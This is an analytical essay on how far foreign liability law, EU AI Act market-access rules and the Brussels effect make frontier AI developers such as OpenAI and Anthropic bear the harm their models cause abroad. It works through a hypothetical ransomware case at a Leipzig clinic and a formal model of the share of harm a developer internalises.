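# How far foreign liability and market rules make frontier AI developers bear the harm they cause

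## Safety externalities and how foreign law reaches a developer

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest, have their headquarters in San Francisco and answer mainly to American law, but people in almost every country use their products. When a frontier model contributes to harm abroad, how much the developer pays, if anything, depends largely on how far the victim's country can apply and enforce its law against a foreign company.

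In a hypothetical case, a developer in California sells subscriptions to its model worldwide. A criminal in Germany buys one for €20 a month and uses the model to write software that locks a clinic in Leipzig out of its own records. The clinic postpones an operation, and the patient suffers a permanent injury that costs her €400,000 in care and lost earnings. The police never find the criminal. The developer could have made the attack less likely with a better filter on requests for malicious code, but the filter would have taken engineering time and annoyed legitimate users with refusals. The developer would have borne those burdens itself, whereas it bears none of the €400,000 loss unless some law makes it pay.

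A safety externality is the expected harm from a developer's AI that falls on others and the developer does not pay for. Expected harm is the probability of the harm times its size. If the model makes an attack like the one in Leipzig 1% likely in a given year, the expected harm is €4,000 a year, even in years without an attack. Suppose a filter costing €3,000 a year would remove the risk. Society would gain from the filter, but a developer that expects to pay for only half of any harm would save only €2,000 a year by installing it, and so has no financial reason to do so. Internalising the harm means making the developer bear a cost that would otherwise fall on others. The filter becomes worth buying for the developer once it expects to bear more than three quarters of the harm.

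Developers also have other motives, such as reputation, and one has taken on a broader duty through its legal form. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains to prospective shareholders that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance their financial interests against the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. This duty has no national limit, so it covers the patient in Leipzig. But she could not sue to enforce it, because Delaware law, which governs the company, gives that right only to stockholders.

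### Why the externality is larger across a border

When a developer and a victim live in the same country, the same government has authority over the developer and answers to the victim. When they live in different countries, no one government does both. If a San Francisco developer's model harms a patient in Germany, the German government answers to the patient but has no authority over the developer's office. The California and US federal governments have that authority, but they don't answer to the patient, who does not vote in their elections.

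American regulatory practice discounts harm abroad fairly explicitly. Under Circular A-4, guidance that the White House budget office issued in 2003 and the Trump administration reinstated in 2025, federal agencies weighing a new rule focus on its benefits and costs to US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately.

A government that counts only domestic harm can reject safety rules that are worth having. Suppose a mandatory test would cost American developers $10 million and prevent $6 million of expected harm at home and $18 million abroad. The test prevents $24 million of harm in total, but it loses $4 million if only Americans are counted. The American government would have to value a dollar of foreign harm at more than about 22 cents for the benefits to exceed the cost. As the share of harm that falls abroad grows, more worthwhile rules fail in this way.

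Home regulation still protects foreigners incidentally. If American law requires a developer to test a model for hacking ability and the developer sells the same model in Germany, people there benefit too. National borders therefore matter most for safeguards whose domestic benefits alone do not justify them, and for safeguards that a developer can turn on in one country and leave off in another.

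### Where the users and the revenue are

OpenAI's ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Adam Fry, who heads OpenAI's consumer products, gave that number in New York on 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The United States has roughly 340 million inhabitants, so even if all of them used ChatGPT every week, more than 70% of its users would live elsewhere.

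The true share abroad must be higher than that. Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, said in November that India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). He gave no current total, but India had passed 100 million in February, and he said the number had doubled since January, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *印度ChatGPT周活跃用户超美国，登顶全球最大市场* (2026). If India now has about 200 million users, the United States has fewer, and the American share of the worldwide total is below a sixth. This is a rough estimate, but no plausible correction would bring that share near half.

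Southern (2026) reports from company data, in *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English*, that most active users on ChatGPT's consumer plans now write in languages other than English. Charts in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) show that weekly users have increased on every continent since July 2023, fastest in Africa and Asia.

Anthropic's revenue is much more American than the use of its chatbot, Claude. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a brief on the company's stock-market filing, 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Total revenue that year was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026), which cites Reuters' account of the draft, so the foreign part came to about $1.5 billion. These figures may not show where people use the models, because 47% of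 sales went through distributors such as Amazon and Google, and a distributor's customer may sign a contract in one place while people use the model in another. Consumers outside the United States accounted for 80% of Claude's use in 2025, according to a news summary, *Anthropic to triple international workforce as AI models drive growth outside US* (2025).

The gap between those two figures affects what foreign governments can do. Their leverage over a developer comes mostly from the money it earns on their territory, but their citizens' exposure to harm comes from use, and some harms depend on neither local revenue nor local use. India is the clearest example of the gap. It has the most ChatGPT users of any country, but Singh, in the interview that EconoTimes cites, also described how hard it is to turn Indian users into paying subscribers. Losing the Indian market would therefore cost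 OpenAI far less than the number of users suggests. A model can also harm people who don't use it. The patient in Leipzig never did, and the attacker could as easily have been in Toronto. If a harm spread across the world in proportion to population, about 96% of the victims would be outside the United States, regardless of where the developer made its sales.

### Three channels

The patient could sue. German courts hear claims over wrongful acts when the injury occurred in their district. Under the EU's Rome II regulation, they normally apply the law of the country where the damage happened, here Germany. Liability is the legal duty to compensate people for harm after it has happened. Under an ordinary fault rule, she would have to prove that the developer was careless, perhaps by showing that it left out a filter its competitors used. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness.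 The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, extends strict liability for defective products to software and AI.

Liability can prevent harm because a developer that foresees claims has a reason to avoid them. Its main attraction is that the amount owed grows with the damage. Its weakness is that several conditions must be met before the developer owes anything. If a model writes malicious code that disrupts a clinic and harms a patient, someone has to discover which model wrote it and persuade a court that the model made a difference. If the clinic never learns which model was involved, the developer pays nothing. Even a patient who wins in a German court may need a US court to enforce the judgment, since the developer's assets may all be in the United States.

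A market access condition is a requirement that a firm must meet before or while selling in a jurisdiction, as with medicines and cars, or face fines or exclusion. A regulator can enforce it without a victim or a lawsuit. For example, it can penalise a developer for failing to test its model for hacking ability even if no attack has occurred. But the penalty depends on the breach and the size of the firm, and may depend little on the damage. Fines also go to the government, so victims receive nothing from them. A developer that meets the condition pays only for compliance, and other people still bear any remaining harm. Market access conditions can therefore make a model safer without making the developer bear much of the remaining harm.

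The third channel works without any legal order. A developer that has built a filter to satisfy European regulators may find it cheaper to run one version of its model everywhere than to maintain two. This is the de facto Brussels effect, in which firms apply an EU rule outside the EU although no law there requires it. A clinic in Brazil, for example, then gets the European filter even though European officials have no say there. Alternatively, the firm can differentiate, offering the compliant version where the law demands it and another version elsewhere. Of the three channels, only this one could protect people whose governments have neither strict laws nor a market large enough to give them leverage over developers. It is also the least secure, since the developer can reverse its choice whenever the costs change.

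### Extraterritorial law and the Brussels effect

Lawyers and journalists often use "Brussels effect" for any European influence on foreign companies. The independent scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four meanings. The first is extraterritorial application, where an EU law binds companies outside the EU for conduct that has effects inside it. The second is copying by foreign legislatures, such as Chile's. The third is the indirect spread of EU rules through treaties and technical standards. The fourth is voluntary adoption by companies. Anu Bradford, who coined the phrase, used it mainly in this last sense, in which companies "voluntarily extend the EU's rule to govern their global operations". Greenleaf's example of voluntary adoption is Anthropic.

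Greenleaf also counts extraterritorial law as part of the Brussels effect. For judging how much harm a developer bears, it is better to keep the two separate, because they protect different people by different means. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, claims extraterritorial reach. It binds a Californian company that places a model on the European market, and it also covers AI systems run from abroad if people use their output in the EU. Penalties back that claim, but it ends where the European market ends, so the Act doesn't oblige the company to protect a clinic in São Paulo. If the company does so anyway, to avoid making a second version, that is the de facto Brussels effect. If Brazil's legislature copies the European rule into Brazilian law, that is the de jure Brussels effect, and the company then faces a Brazilian regulator too.

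With AI models, it can be hard in practice to separate what a developer does for Europe from what it does for other markets, because some European duties apply to the model as a whole. A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities in order to sell it in Europe has tested it for users everywhere, and only the safeguards it adds afterwards can differ by country.

### What the AI Act can do to a model's developer

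The Act is the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Most of it concerns particular uses. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and, since the start of December 2026, apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can be used for many tasks. Those rules apply directly to the developer, whatever its customers do with the model.

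Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, pass certain information to authorities and to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A provider based outside the EU generally also has to appoint a representative there.

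The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The risks include cyber offence, chemical and biological incidents, and loss of control over the AI. The hacking tool in the Leipzig case falls under cyber offence. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way for providers to show that they comply. But the Act requires them to deal with systemic risks only "at Union level", so the Commission would have little to enforce if a danger threatened only people outside Europe.

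For a year these duties came without sanctions. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the Act against providers of general-purpose models, has been able to use its full powers. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can then request that the provider bring the model into line, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also removes the model from those who already have it. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers apply wherever the company is based, and refusing to hand over information is punishable by itself (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Members of the public can file complaints with the AI Office, and employees can report violations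 confidentially, but neither route leads to compensation.

The ceiling on fines is tied to worldwide turnover, so it rises with sales in America, and the EU partly avoids the leverage problem that India faces. The relevant turnover is that of the preceding financial year, so the ceiling lags behind the growth of a company expanding as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million, or 1% of what the company spent on operations in 2025. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to *Anthropic* by the investment research firm Sacra, so a fine imposed in 2027 could exceed $1 billion.

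Exclusion from the European market could cost a developer more than a fine. Anthropic's foreign markets brought in about $1.5 billion in 2025, eleven times that year's largest possible fine. Europe supplied only part of that, and a company that loses customers also saves the computing cost of serving them. If half of its European revenue were margin, a year's exclusion would cost the company more than the maximum fine once Europe supplied over 6% of its total revenue. Either sanction is hundreds of times larger than the cost of the injury to one patient in Leipzig, so a developer would be foolish to risk it to save the price of a cheap filter. But both sanctions would be far smaller than the damage from a disaster that cost tens of billions of euros.

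## How to calculate the share of harm a developer bears

The developer in the Leipzig case would buy its filter only if it expected to pay for more than three quarters of the harm. Whether a real developer expects to pay that much depends on where its victims live and what the law does for them there. The internalised share, written φ (the Greek letter phi), is the fraction of the total harm that the developer expects to pay for. It is a sum with one term for each country:

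φ = sum over countries of (share of the harm falling there) × (part of it the law lets victims recover from the developer) × (chance that they win and collect)

Suppose a tenth of the harm from a model falls in Brazil. If Brazilian law entitles the victims to half of their losses and they have a one in five chance of winning and collecting, Brazil adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01 to φ, the share of harm the developer bears. Because the three numbers are multiplied, even a generous law adds nothing to φ in a country where no victim can collect.

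The last two numbers vary widely between countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) lists the main causes as uncertainty over which court may hear a case, the choice of applicable law, different standards of compensation, and courts of very different capacity. One of Tran's examples is an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not proceed, so any harm he suffered added nothing to OpenAI's φ.

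In another of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model, and the chatbot gives patients wrong advice. The local company's liability is fairly clear but the developer's is unsettled, and the patients might recover everything they lost without the developer paying anything. The developer could still bear some of the cost through its prices, because businesses will pay more for a model that causes them fewer problems. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one developer sells to several competing firms that bear the cost of accidents. The developer invests in safety, but often too little, because its fees capture only part of what its customers gain.

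### From the share to spending on safety

Let x be the amount a developer spends on safety, H the harm to other people if a disaster happens, and p(x) the probability of the disaster at that level of spending. A developer that cares only about money chooses x to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

x + φ·H·p(x)

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) defines the efficient level of care the same way for accidents of any kind, except that he counts all of the harm (φ = 1).

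The answer depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. A simple assumption is that every extra dollar removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains:

p(x) = p₀·e<sup>−kx</sup>

Here p₀ is the probability of disaster if the developer spends nothing, and k measures how effectively spending reduces it. If k is 1 per $100 million, each $69 million spent halves the remaining risk.

One more dollar of spending lowers the probability by k·p(x), and so lowers the developer's expected payments by φ·H·k·p(x). The developer goes on spending until that saving has shrunk to exactly one dollar. At that point φ·H·k·p(x) = 1, which gives the remaining probability and, from it, the spending:

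p = 1/(kφH)

x = ln(kφH·p₀)/k

Expected harm, H times the remaining probability, equals 1/(kφ). It is therefore half as large when the developer expects to pay for twice as large a share of the harm. It does not depend on H, because a developer facing a disaster ten times as large spends enough to make it ten times less likely. This holds only while the developer can pay what it owes.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A disaster would cost $10 billion, its probability without safety spending is 0.5, and k is 1 per $100 million. The harm falls partly in the developer's home country, partly in the EU and partly elsewhere.

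| | Share of harm | Part recoverable in law | Chance of winning and collecting | Recovered | Added to φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 40% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 0.12 |
| EU | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Elsewhere | 40% | 25% | 20% | 5% | 0.02 |

The total is φ = 0.16. The developer spends $208 million, which leaves a 6.25% chance of disaster, or $625 million of expected harm.

Now suppose that the EU makes it easier to sue, and European victims recover 40% of their losses instead of 10%. φ rises to 0.22, the developer's spending rises by $32 million to $240 million, and the remaining probability falls to 4.5%. Expected harm falls by $170 million, or 27%, to $455 million. Most of that reduction benefits people outside the EU, because the model is safer everywhere.

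To achieve this, a reform has to raise both factors. If European law entitled victims to compensation for all their losses but their chance of winning and collecting stayed at 20%, they would recover 20% of those losses on average, and φ would reach only 0.18.

| | φ | Safety spending | Remaining probability | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU victims recover 10% | 0.16 | $208m | 6.25% | $625m | $833m |
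| EU victims recover 40% | 0.22 | $240m | 4.5% | $455m | $694m |
| EU victims recover everything | 0.34 | $283m | 2.9% | $294m | $577m |
| All victims recover everything | 1 | $391m | 1% | $100m | $491m |

The last row is the best outcome for society, because the developer then counts all the harm as its own loss. European liability alone cannot achieve this, because only a fifth of the harm falls in Europe. Even if every European victim were fully compensated, φ would reach only 0.34.

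The effect of a foreign reform also depends on the law at home. If home victims recovered 80% of their losses rather than 30%, the same European reform would raise φ from 0.36 to 0.42 and cut expected harm by 14%, compared with 27% at the lower recovery rate. In this example, a developer whose φ is below 0.02 spends nothing to reduce harm, because the first dollar it spent would save it less than a dollar. A foreign law that raised φ from 0.005 to 0.015 would therefore triple the developer's expected payments without changing its conduct.

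These results depend on the assumed curve. In *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, the economist Jones uses the same curve to ask how much society should spend on preventing human extinction, but his baseline assumes that no amount of money can remove half of the risk. If that were also true of half the risk in the example above, the European reform would still prevent $170 million of expected harm, but this would be only 5% of a total of about $3.1 billion. Tsoy, who studies everyday errors such as bad advice and toxic language, uses a curve on which the returns to safety training diminish more slowly. If doubling spending halves the risk, expected harm is inversely proportional to the square root of φ, and the reform cuts it by 15%. The reform reduces expected harm on every curve, but nobody knows which curve describes catastrophic risks from AI.

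### When the claims exceed the developer's assets

A developer cannot pay more than it has. Shavell gives the example of a person with assets of $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000. That person will treat the accident exactly like one costing $30,000, because they would lose $30,000 either way. Shavell applies the same point to an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. A party with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes is called judgment-proof, and liability beyond its assets has no deterrent effect.

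Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish insolvency from the "disappearing defendant", whom victims never catch. The clinic that never learns which model wrote the malicious code faces a disappearing defendant, and the chance of winning and collecting already accounts for that. Insolvency needs separate treatment because it depends on the size of the disaster.

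Suppose the same developer has assets of $100 billion and causes a disaster that costs $1 trillion. Home victims suffer 40% of the harm and are entitled to collect 30% of that, or $120 billion, which is more than the developer's assets. European victims may still share in those assets, and a better European law may get them a larger part, but the developer loses $100 billion either way. Its internalised share stays at 0.1, its assets divided by the harm. It spends $621 million, which leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster, or $1 billion of expected harm. The best spending for society would be $852 million, which would leave $100 million of expected harm.

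With φ at 0.16, total claims reach the $100 billion cap when the harm reaches $625 billion, which is less than the harm in this disaster. Beyond that point, raising European recovery does not increase the total the developer pays.

There is an exception when a single test case decides all the home claims. The calculation assumes that 30% recovery comes from many separate lawsuits, of which a predictable number succeed. With a single test case, the developer might avoid liability at home altogether, and foreign claims could then reach assets that the home claims had left untouched.

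Shavell found that the problem is milder under a fault rule than under strict liability. A developer that takes proper care owes nothing under a fault rule, whereas under strict liability care only makes claims less likely. But the fault rule works only if the developer has enough to lose. In the trillion-dollar example, proper care costs $852 million. Taking less care has an expected cost of $721 million, made up of $621 million in spending and a 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion. The developer would therefore take less than proper care unless it had about $370 billion or more to lose.

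A hundred billion dollars is a realistic order of magnitude. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it went public (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026), and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). At the rates above, home claims would exhaust this roughly $200 billion only in a disaster costing about $1.7 trillion. But Tully also counts $441 billion in payments for computing capacity that Anthropic cannot cancel, and in a bankruptcy the computing suppliers would compete with the victims for the same money.

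Cash may also understate what a developer could lose and what it could pay. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Most of that value comes from profits that investors expect in future, which the owners would also lose if the company failed. The company could issue new shares to pay its victims, but it would be selling them just after a disaster, when investors might want them least.

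Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether developers could survive a $20 billion liability, which is about the most that commercial insurers would cover. Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while many of the start-ups probably could not. Anthropic's finances have since grown enough to pass that test. Trout also doubts that the asset cap matters much in practice, and guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. If Trout is right, liability in general is a weaker deterrent, because people who would ignore an extra $80 billion at stake would hardly respond to a change in European product law.

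Insurance could in principle lift the cap, but a developer has little reason to buy it. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would not otherwise bear. For the developer facing the trillion-dollar disaster, the share would be nine tenths. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as Shavell (2005) analyses in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, but insurers' capacity is also limited. Trout puts the capital behind all American property and casualty insurance at about $1.1 trillion. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that the whole industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

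### When the developer protects only European users

The $170 million gain from the European reform depends on the developer making one model safer for everyone. If it instead adds the same safeguards only to its European service, the probability of harm in Europe falls at best from 6.25% to 4.5%, and it stays at 6.25% everywhere else. Expected harm then falls by $34 million, a fifth of the earlier figure. Even that is optimistic, because someone who attacks a clinic in Leipzig may be using the Canadian version.

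Worldwide safeguards cost the developer $32 million and reduce its expected payments by $14 million in Europe and $24 million in other countries, a net gain of $6 million. Safeguards limited to Europe save only the $14 million, so the developer gains more from them only if they cost less than about $8 million, a quarter of the worldwide cost. If the main cost is engineering work, which is about the same for one country as for fifty, the developer will apply the safeguards worldwide. If the main cost is losing customers annoyed by refusals, and Europe has a fifth of the customers, European safeguards cost about a fifth as much as worldwide ones, and the developer will limit them to Europe.

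Stronger liability at home makes the worldwide version more attractive. If the developer had no claims to avoid outside Europe, it would have no financial reason to protect people there unless a separate version cost more than the worldwide one.

### Market access conditions work differently

Liability affects the developer's decision through φ, H and p(x), while a market access condition affects it through profit. Let π be the profit the developer expects from a market and C the cost of meeting the condition there. The developer complies if π is greater than C and otherwise leaves, though it may defy the rule if it expects to escape the fine. This comparison doesn't include the size or probability of the disaster, so the developer faces the same choice whether or not harm ever occurs.

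A condition on market access can therefore greatly reduce harm even where liability has little effect. Suppose the EU requires every developer that sells there to spend the socially best amount on its model, which is $391 million in the ten-billion-dollar example. A developer that would have spent $208 million must spend another $183 million, but its expected payments to victims fall by $84 million, so complying costs it a net $99 million. If it earns more than that in Europe, it complies, and expected harm falls from $625 million to $100 million. Liability in Europe could not do this even if every European victim recovered in full. In the trillion-dollar example, where foreign liability added nothing, complying would cost the judgment-proof developer about $140 million net and cut expected harm by nine tenths.

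φ has not changed in either case. In the ten-billion-dollar example the developer still expects to pay for 16% of whatever harm remains.

The independence from harm also has a drawback, because a developer will comply with a useless requirement as readily as a useful one if both cost the same. The regulator therefore has to know what to ask for, whereas under liability the developer has to work that out for itself. The condition is also weaker where the market is less profitable, which limits what a country like India can demand. A government that asks for too much may lose the developer. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety rules raise investment in safety, but strict ones cut profits and may drive the developer out of the market. Its departure would not protect the clinic in Leipzig from an attacker who uses the model from another country.

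### Reputation, rivals and mistaken courts

The model counts only what courts and regulators make a developer pay, but a developer would also lose customers after a disaster. If the developer in the ten-billion-dollar example expected to lose $1 billion of business this way, it would cut the probability of a disaster to 3.8% before any European reform, and the reform would then reduce expected harm by 19% instead of 27%. So the more a developer expects to lose from a damaged reputation, the less foreign liability further reduces expected harm. However, Trout expects a disaster comparable to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island to damage every AI company's reputation, and no company has a financial reason to count the damage to its competitors.

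Competition can reduce what a developer spends on safety. Time spent on safety gives rivals a chance to release a better model, so a dollar of safety can cost a developer more than a dollar. If each dollar also costs it a dollar in lost sales, the remaining probability doubles, to 12.5%. Anthropic acknowledges this pressure in its prospectus, saying that its models' abilities may advance faster than the safety measures for them, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Competition can also increase spending on safety. In Tsoy's model, the firms that build products on a developer's AI model invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because each wants to gain on the others. That result covers minor errors that the firms themselves pay for, so it is weak evidence about catastrophes whose costs fall on strangers.

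Court mistakes can also change φ, which falls if courts regularly award victims too little or miss cases, and rises if they award too much or add punitive damages. If φ exceeds 1, the developer spends more on safety than the harm justifies. Courts may also blame a developer for harm that its model had nothing to do with. The developer pays these awards however careful it has been, so they add a fixed amount to its costs and give it no reason to spend more on safety. But they reduce its profit in that country, and enough of them could make it leave.

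## Two views of foreign market rules: adopted worldwide or kept local

If the EU made a filter against malicious code a condition of sale, the developer in the Leipzig case would install it for its German customers, but European law would not require it to protect a clinic in Brazil. Scholars disagree about whether companies would extend such protections anyway. Anu Bradford and those who build on her work expect companies to apply many European rules worldwide, because a second version often costs more than it saves. Sceptics expect companies to keep most safeguards inside Europe, and they doubt that other governments will make up for this by copying European law.

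### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU exports its standards without needing international institutions or the cooperation of other countries. According to Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, companies extend European rules to other markets only when five conditions hold together:

1. The government's consumer market is so large and uniform that global companies can't afford to leave it.
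2. The government has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise and powers to turn market size into enforceable rules.
3. It has the political will to write strict rules. The United States has the market and the institutions, but Bradford thinks it has mostly lacked the will since the early 1990s.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Investors can shift their money to escape a financial rule, whereas consumers don't emigrate to escape a product rule.
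5. Companies find it hard or expensive to divide their products or conduct between markets.

Bradford relies most on the fifth condition, because it explains why companies follow one standard in some fields and exploit looser rules in others. The obstacle to division can be legal, as with merging companies, which cannot combine in one country and stay separate in another. It can be technical, as when engineers build privacy settings into a product's basic design, or economic, because one large production run is cheaper than two small ones.

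Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, checked the AI Act against these conditions shortly before its adoption. They found that large developers were unlikely to abandon the EU market and that the EU had more regulatory expertise than most governments. Developers cannot escape the Act by moving abroad, because it also applies to providers based outside the EU. A provider can sometimes avoid the rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment by declaring that its system poses little risk. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk has much less room to do this, because the classification depends on computing power or a decision by the Commission. For the developers of the most capable models, the first four conditions are therefore reasonably secure, and most of the dispute concerns the fifth.

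### The 2022 forecast and early forking

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, used the theory to make a forecast for AI. In their account, a company first decides whether selling in Europe is worthwhile, which depends on the absolute size of the European market. It then decides whether to sell the European version elsewhere, which depends more on Europe's share of worldwide sales. They estimate that share at 5 to 20% of spending on AI.

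Offering a separate European version becomes expensive when it must diverge from the version for other markets early in development, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". If a rule affects the training data, the company must build and maintain two systems from that point on. A second version costs almost nothing if the rule affects only the last step. For example, when European rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

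A company that already complies in Europe has paid the fixed cost of developing the safeguard. It will extend the safeguard to the rest of the world if

running cost elsewhere < cost of keeping a second version + claims avoided elsewhere + goodwill gained elsewhere

Suppose a filter costs $80 million a year to run outside Europe, including computing and business lost from customers it annoys. Software to turn it off there costs $1 million, and leaving it on would avoid $24 million of claims. Unless the filter also brings a large gain in goodwill, the developer uses it only in Europe. Now suppose a safeguard trained into the model loses the developer $20 million of business outside Europe, but a second model without it would cost $40 million a year to train, test and update. The developer then sells the safer model everywhere, even if it expects no claims. These invented figures show that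 whether a safeguard is adopted worldwide can depend on where in the system it is built.

Siegmann and Anderljung published in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, and several parts of their forecast are now out of date. The draft law they studied contained no rules for general-purpose models, which they called foundation models. They thought European rules might still reach such models through contracts with business customers, concern for reputation or an amendment to the draft. Legislators did amend it, and developers of these models now have direct duties that the AI Office can enforce. The EU therefore has more control over frontier developers than they had reason to assume.

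Their most confident predictions, about high-risk products such as medical devices, remain untested. The EU has postponed the rules for such products from August 2027 to August 2028, and those for stand-alone uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They drew no firm conclusion on liability. The EU's 1985 product liability law had served as a model for more than a dozen countries, but a study for the Commission counted only 798 court claims under it from 2000 to 2016 (the true number was probably higher), and it was hard to tell whether companies had changed their products in response.

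They also thought American law unlikely to become stricter than European law. Congress has not passed a stricter law so far, but California passed its own law for frontier developers, SB 53, in 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and focuses on "catastrophic risk", a category without a direct counterpart in the AI Act, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. This makes the Brussels effect harder to identify, because a developer that applies the same safeguard in Brazil and Germany may now be doing so because of a law in its home state.

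### Where a separate European version is cheap

Schwab and colleagues report opposite views on whether developers can divide compliance by country. Christoph argues that the trained model can stay the same in every market while only the documentation varies, so running two tiers of compliance costs little. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so a developer that signs the Code will follow it worldwide. Each view is right for some layers of a frontier system.

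A separate version for one market costs the most when the rules cover training data. If European rules required developers to leave out research on making viruses more contagious, a developer that wanted to keep it for American customers would have to train two models from scratch for each new generation. Siegmann and Anderljung mention one exception: a rule requiring training on European data would force companies to build a separate European model, and the rest of the world would not benefit.

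After the main training run, developers train a model further to behave in certain ways, such as refusing requests for malicious code. A developer could use this further training to make two variants of the same base model for a fraction of the cost of two base models, but it would have to test both, repeat every update and divide its computers between them. It could afford a separate European variant, but probably wouldn't find the expense justified if the European rule differed only slightly from its own preference.

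Filters are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers. A developer can turn one off for a given country by changing a setting, and can just as easily change the standing instructions it attaches to each request. Running a filter for more users costs more, however, because it uses computing power, refuses some legitimate customers and may need staff to review suspicious accounts. Siegmann and Anderljung make the same point about social media, citing a report that Facebook used between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators. A separate European version is therefore cheap to make and saves the developer the expense of running the filter elsewhere. The safeguard in the Leipzig case is a filter of this kind, so the Brazilian clinic is less likely to be protected by it.

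The clinic is helped by the fact that attacks can cross borders. An attacker can strike Leipzig from a Brazilian account, which a filter on European accounts would never check. Siegmann and Anderljung expected regulators to accept a good-faith check of a customer's location, for example by internet address. That may be enough for a rule that protects users from bad advice, because the user is also the victim, but it is a poor way to meet a duty to reduce the risk of large cyberattacks in Europe, which can start anywhere. The AI Office would therefore have grounds to ask for a worldwide filter against attacks that cross borders, but not for one that only protects Brazilians from harm in Brazil.

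Release decisions are easy to vary by country. A developer can block a model or a feature in Europe, as some have done, and the main cost is the lost revenue. It can also launch elsewhere first, so that people outside Europe use the model before the checks required by European law are complete.

A company can just as easily limit documentation to one market, but Siegmann and Anderljung thought it would usually give all its customers a document it had already written, since some would value it and few would object. Such a document may help a business in São Paulo choose a safer model, but it doesn't stop an attack. The knowledge gained in preparing it is harder to confine. If tests for the European market reveal a dangerous flaw, the developer knows about it in America too, and an American court may ask why it did nothing there. Siegmann and Anderljung add that this worry could instead lead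 a company to make its European product different enough that the finding would not apply elsewhere.

### Why sceptics expect the rules to stay local

A company may behave the same way everywhere to avoid the cost of a second version, but Frankenreiter argues in *Cost-Based California Effects* that it may also hope to attract customers who will pay more for quality, or to advertise its virtue. The "California effect" is the older name for the spread of one strict jurisdiction's standards. Frankenreiter separates these motives because their consequences differ. When costs drive the decision, a company may apply the European rule abroad even though both it and its customers there would prefer the local one. When it expects to profit from higher standards, nobody has imposed them on those customers. His study of almost 700 websites' privacy policies found that most American services gave Europeans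 better protection than they gave Americans.

A company that extends a safeguard worldwide to please its customers will choose safeguards they notice and value, so it has less reason to extend those that mainly protect third parties. A Brazilian subscriber gains little from a filter that protects a stranger's clinic, and loses something each time the filter blocks a harmless request.

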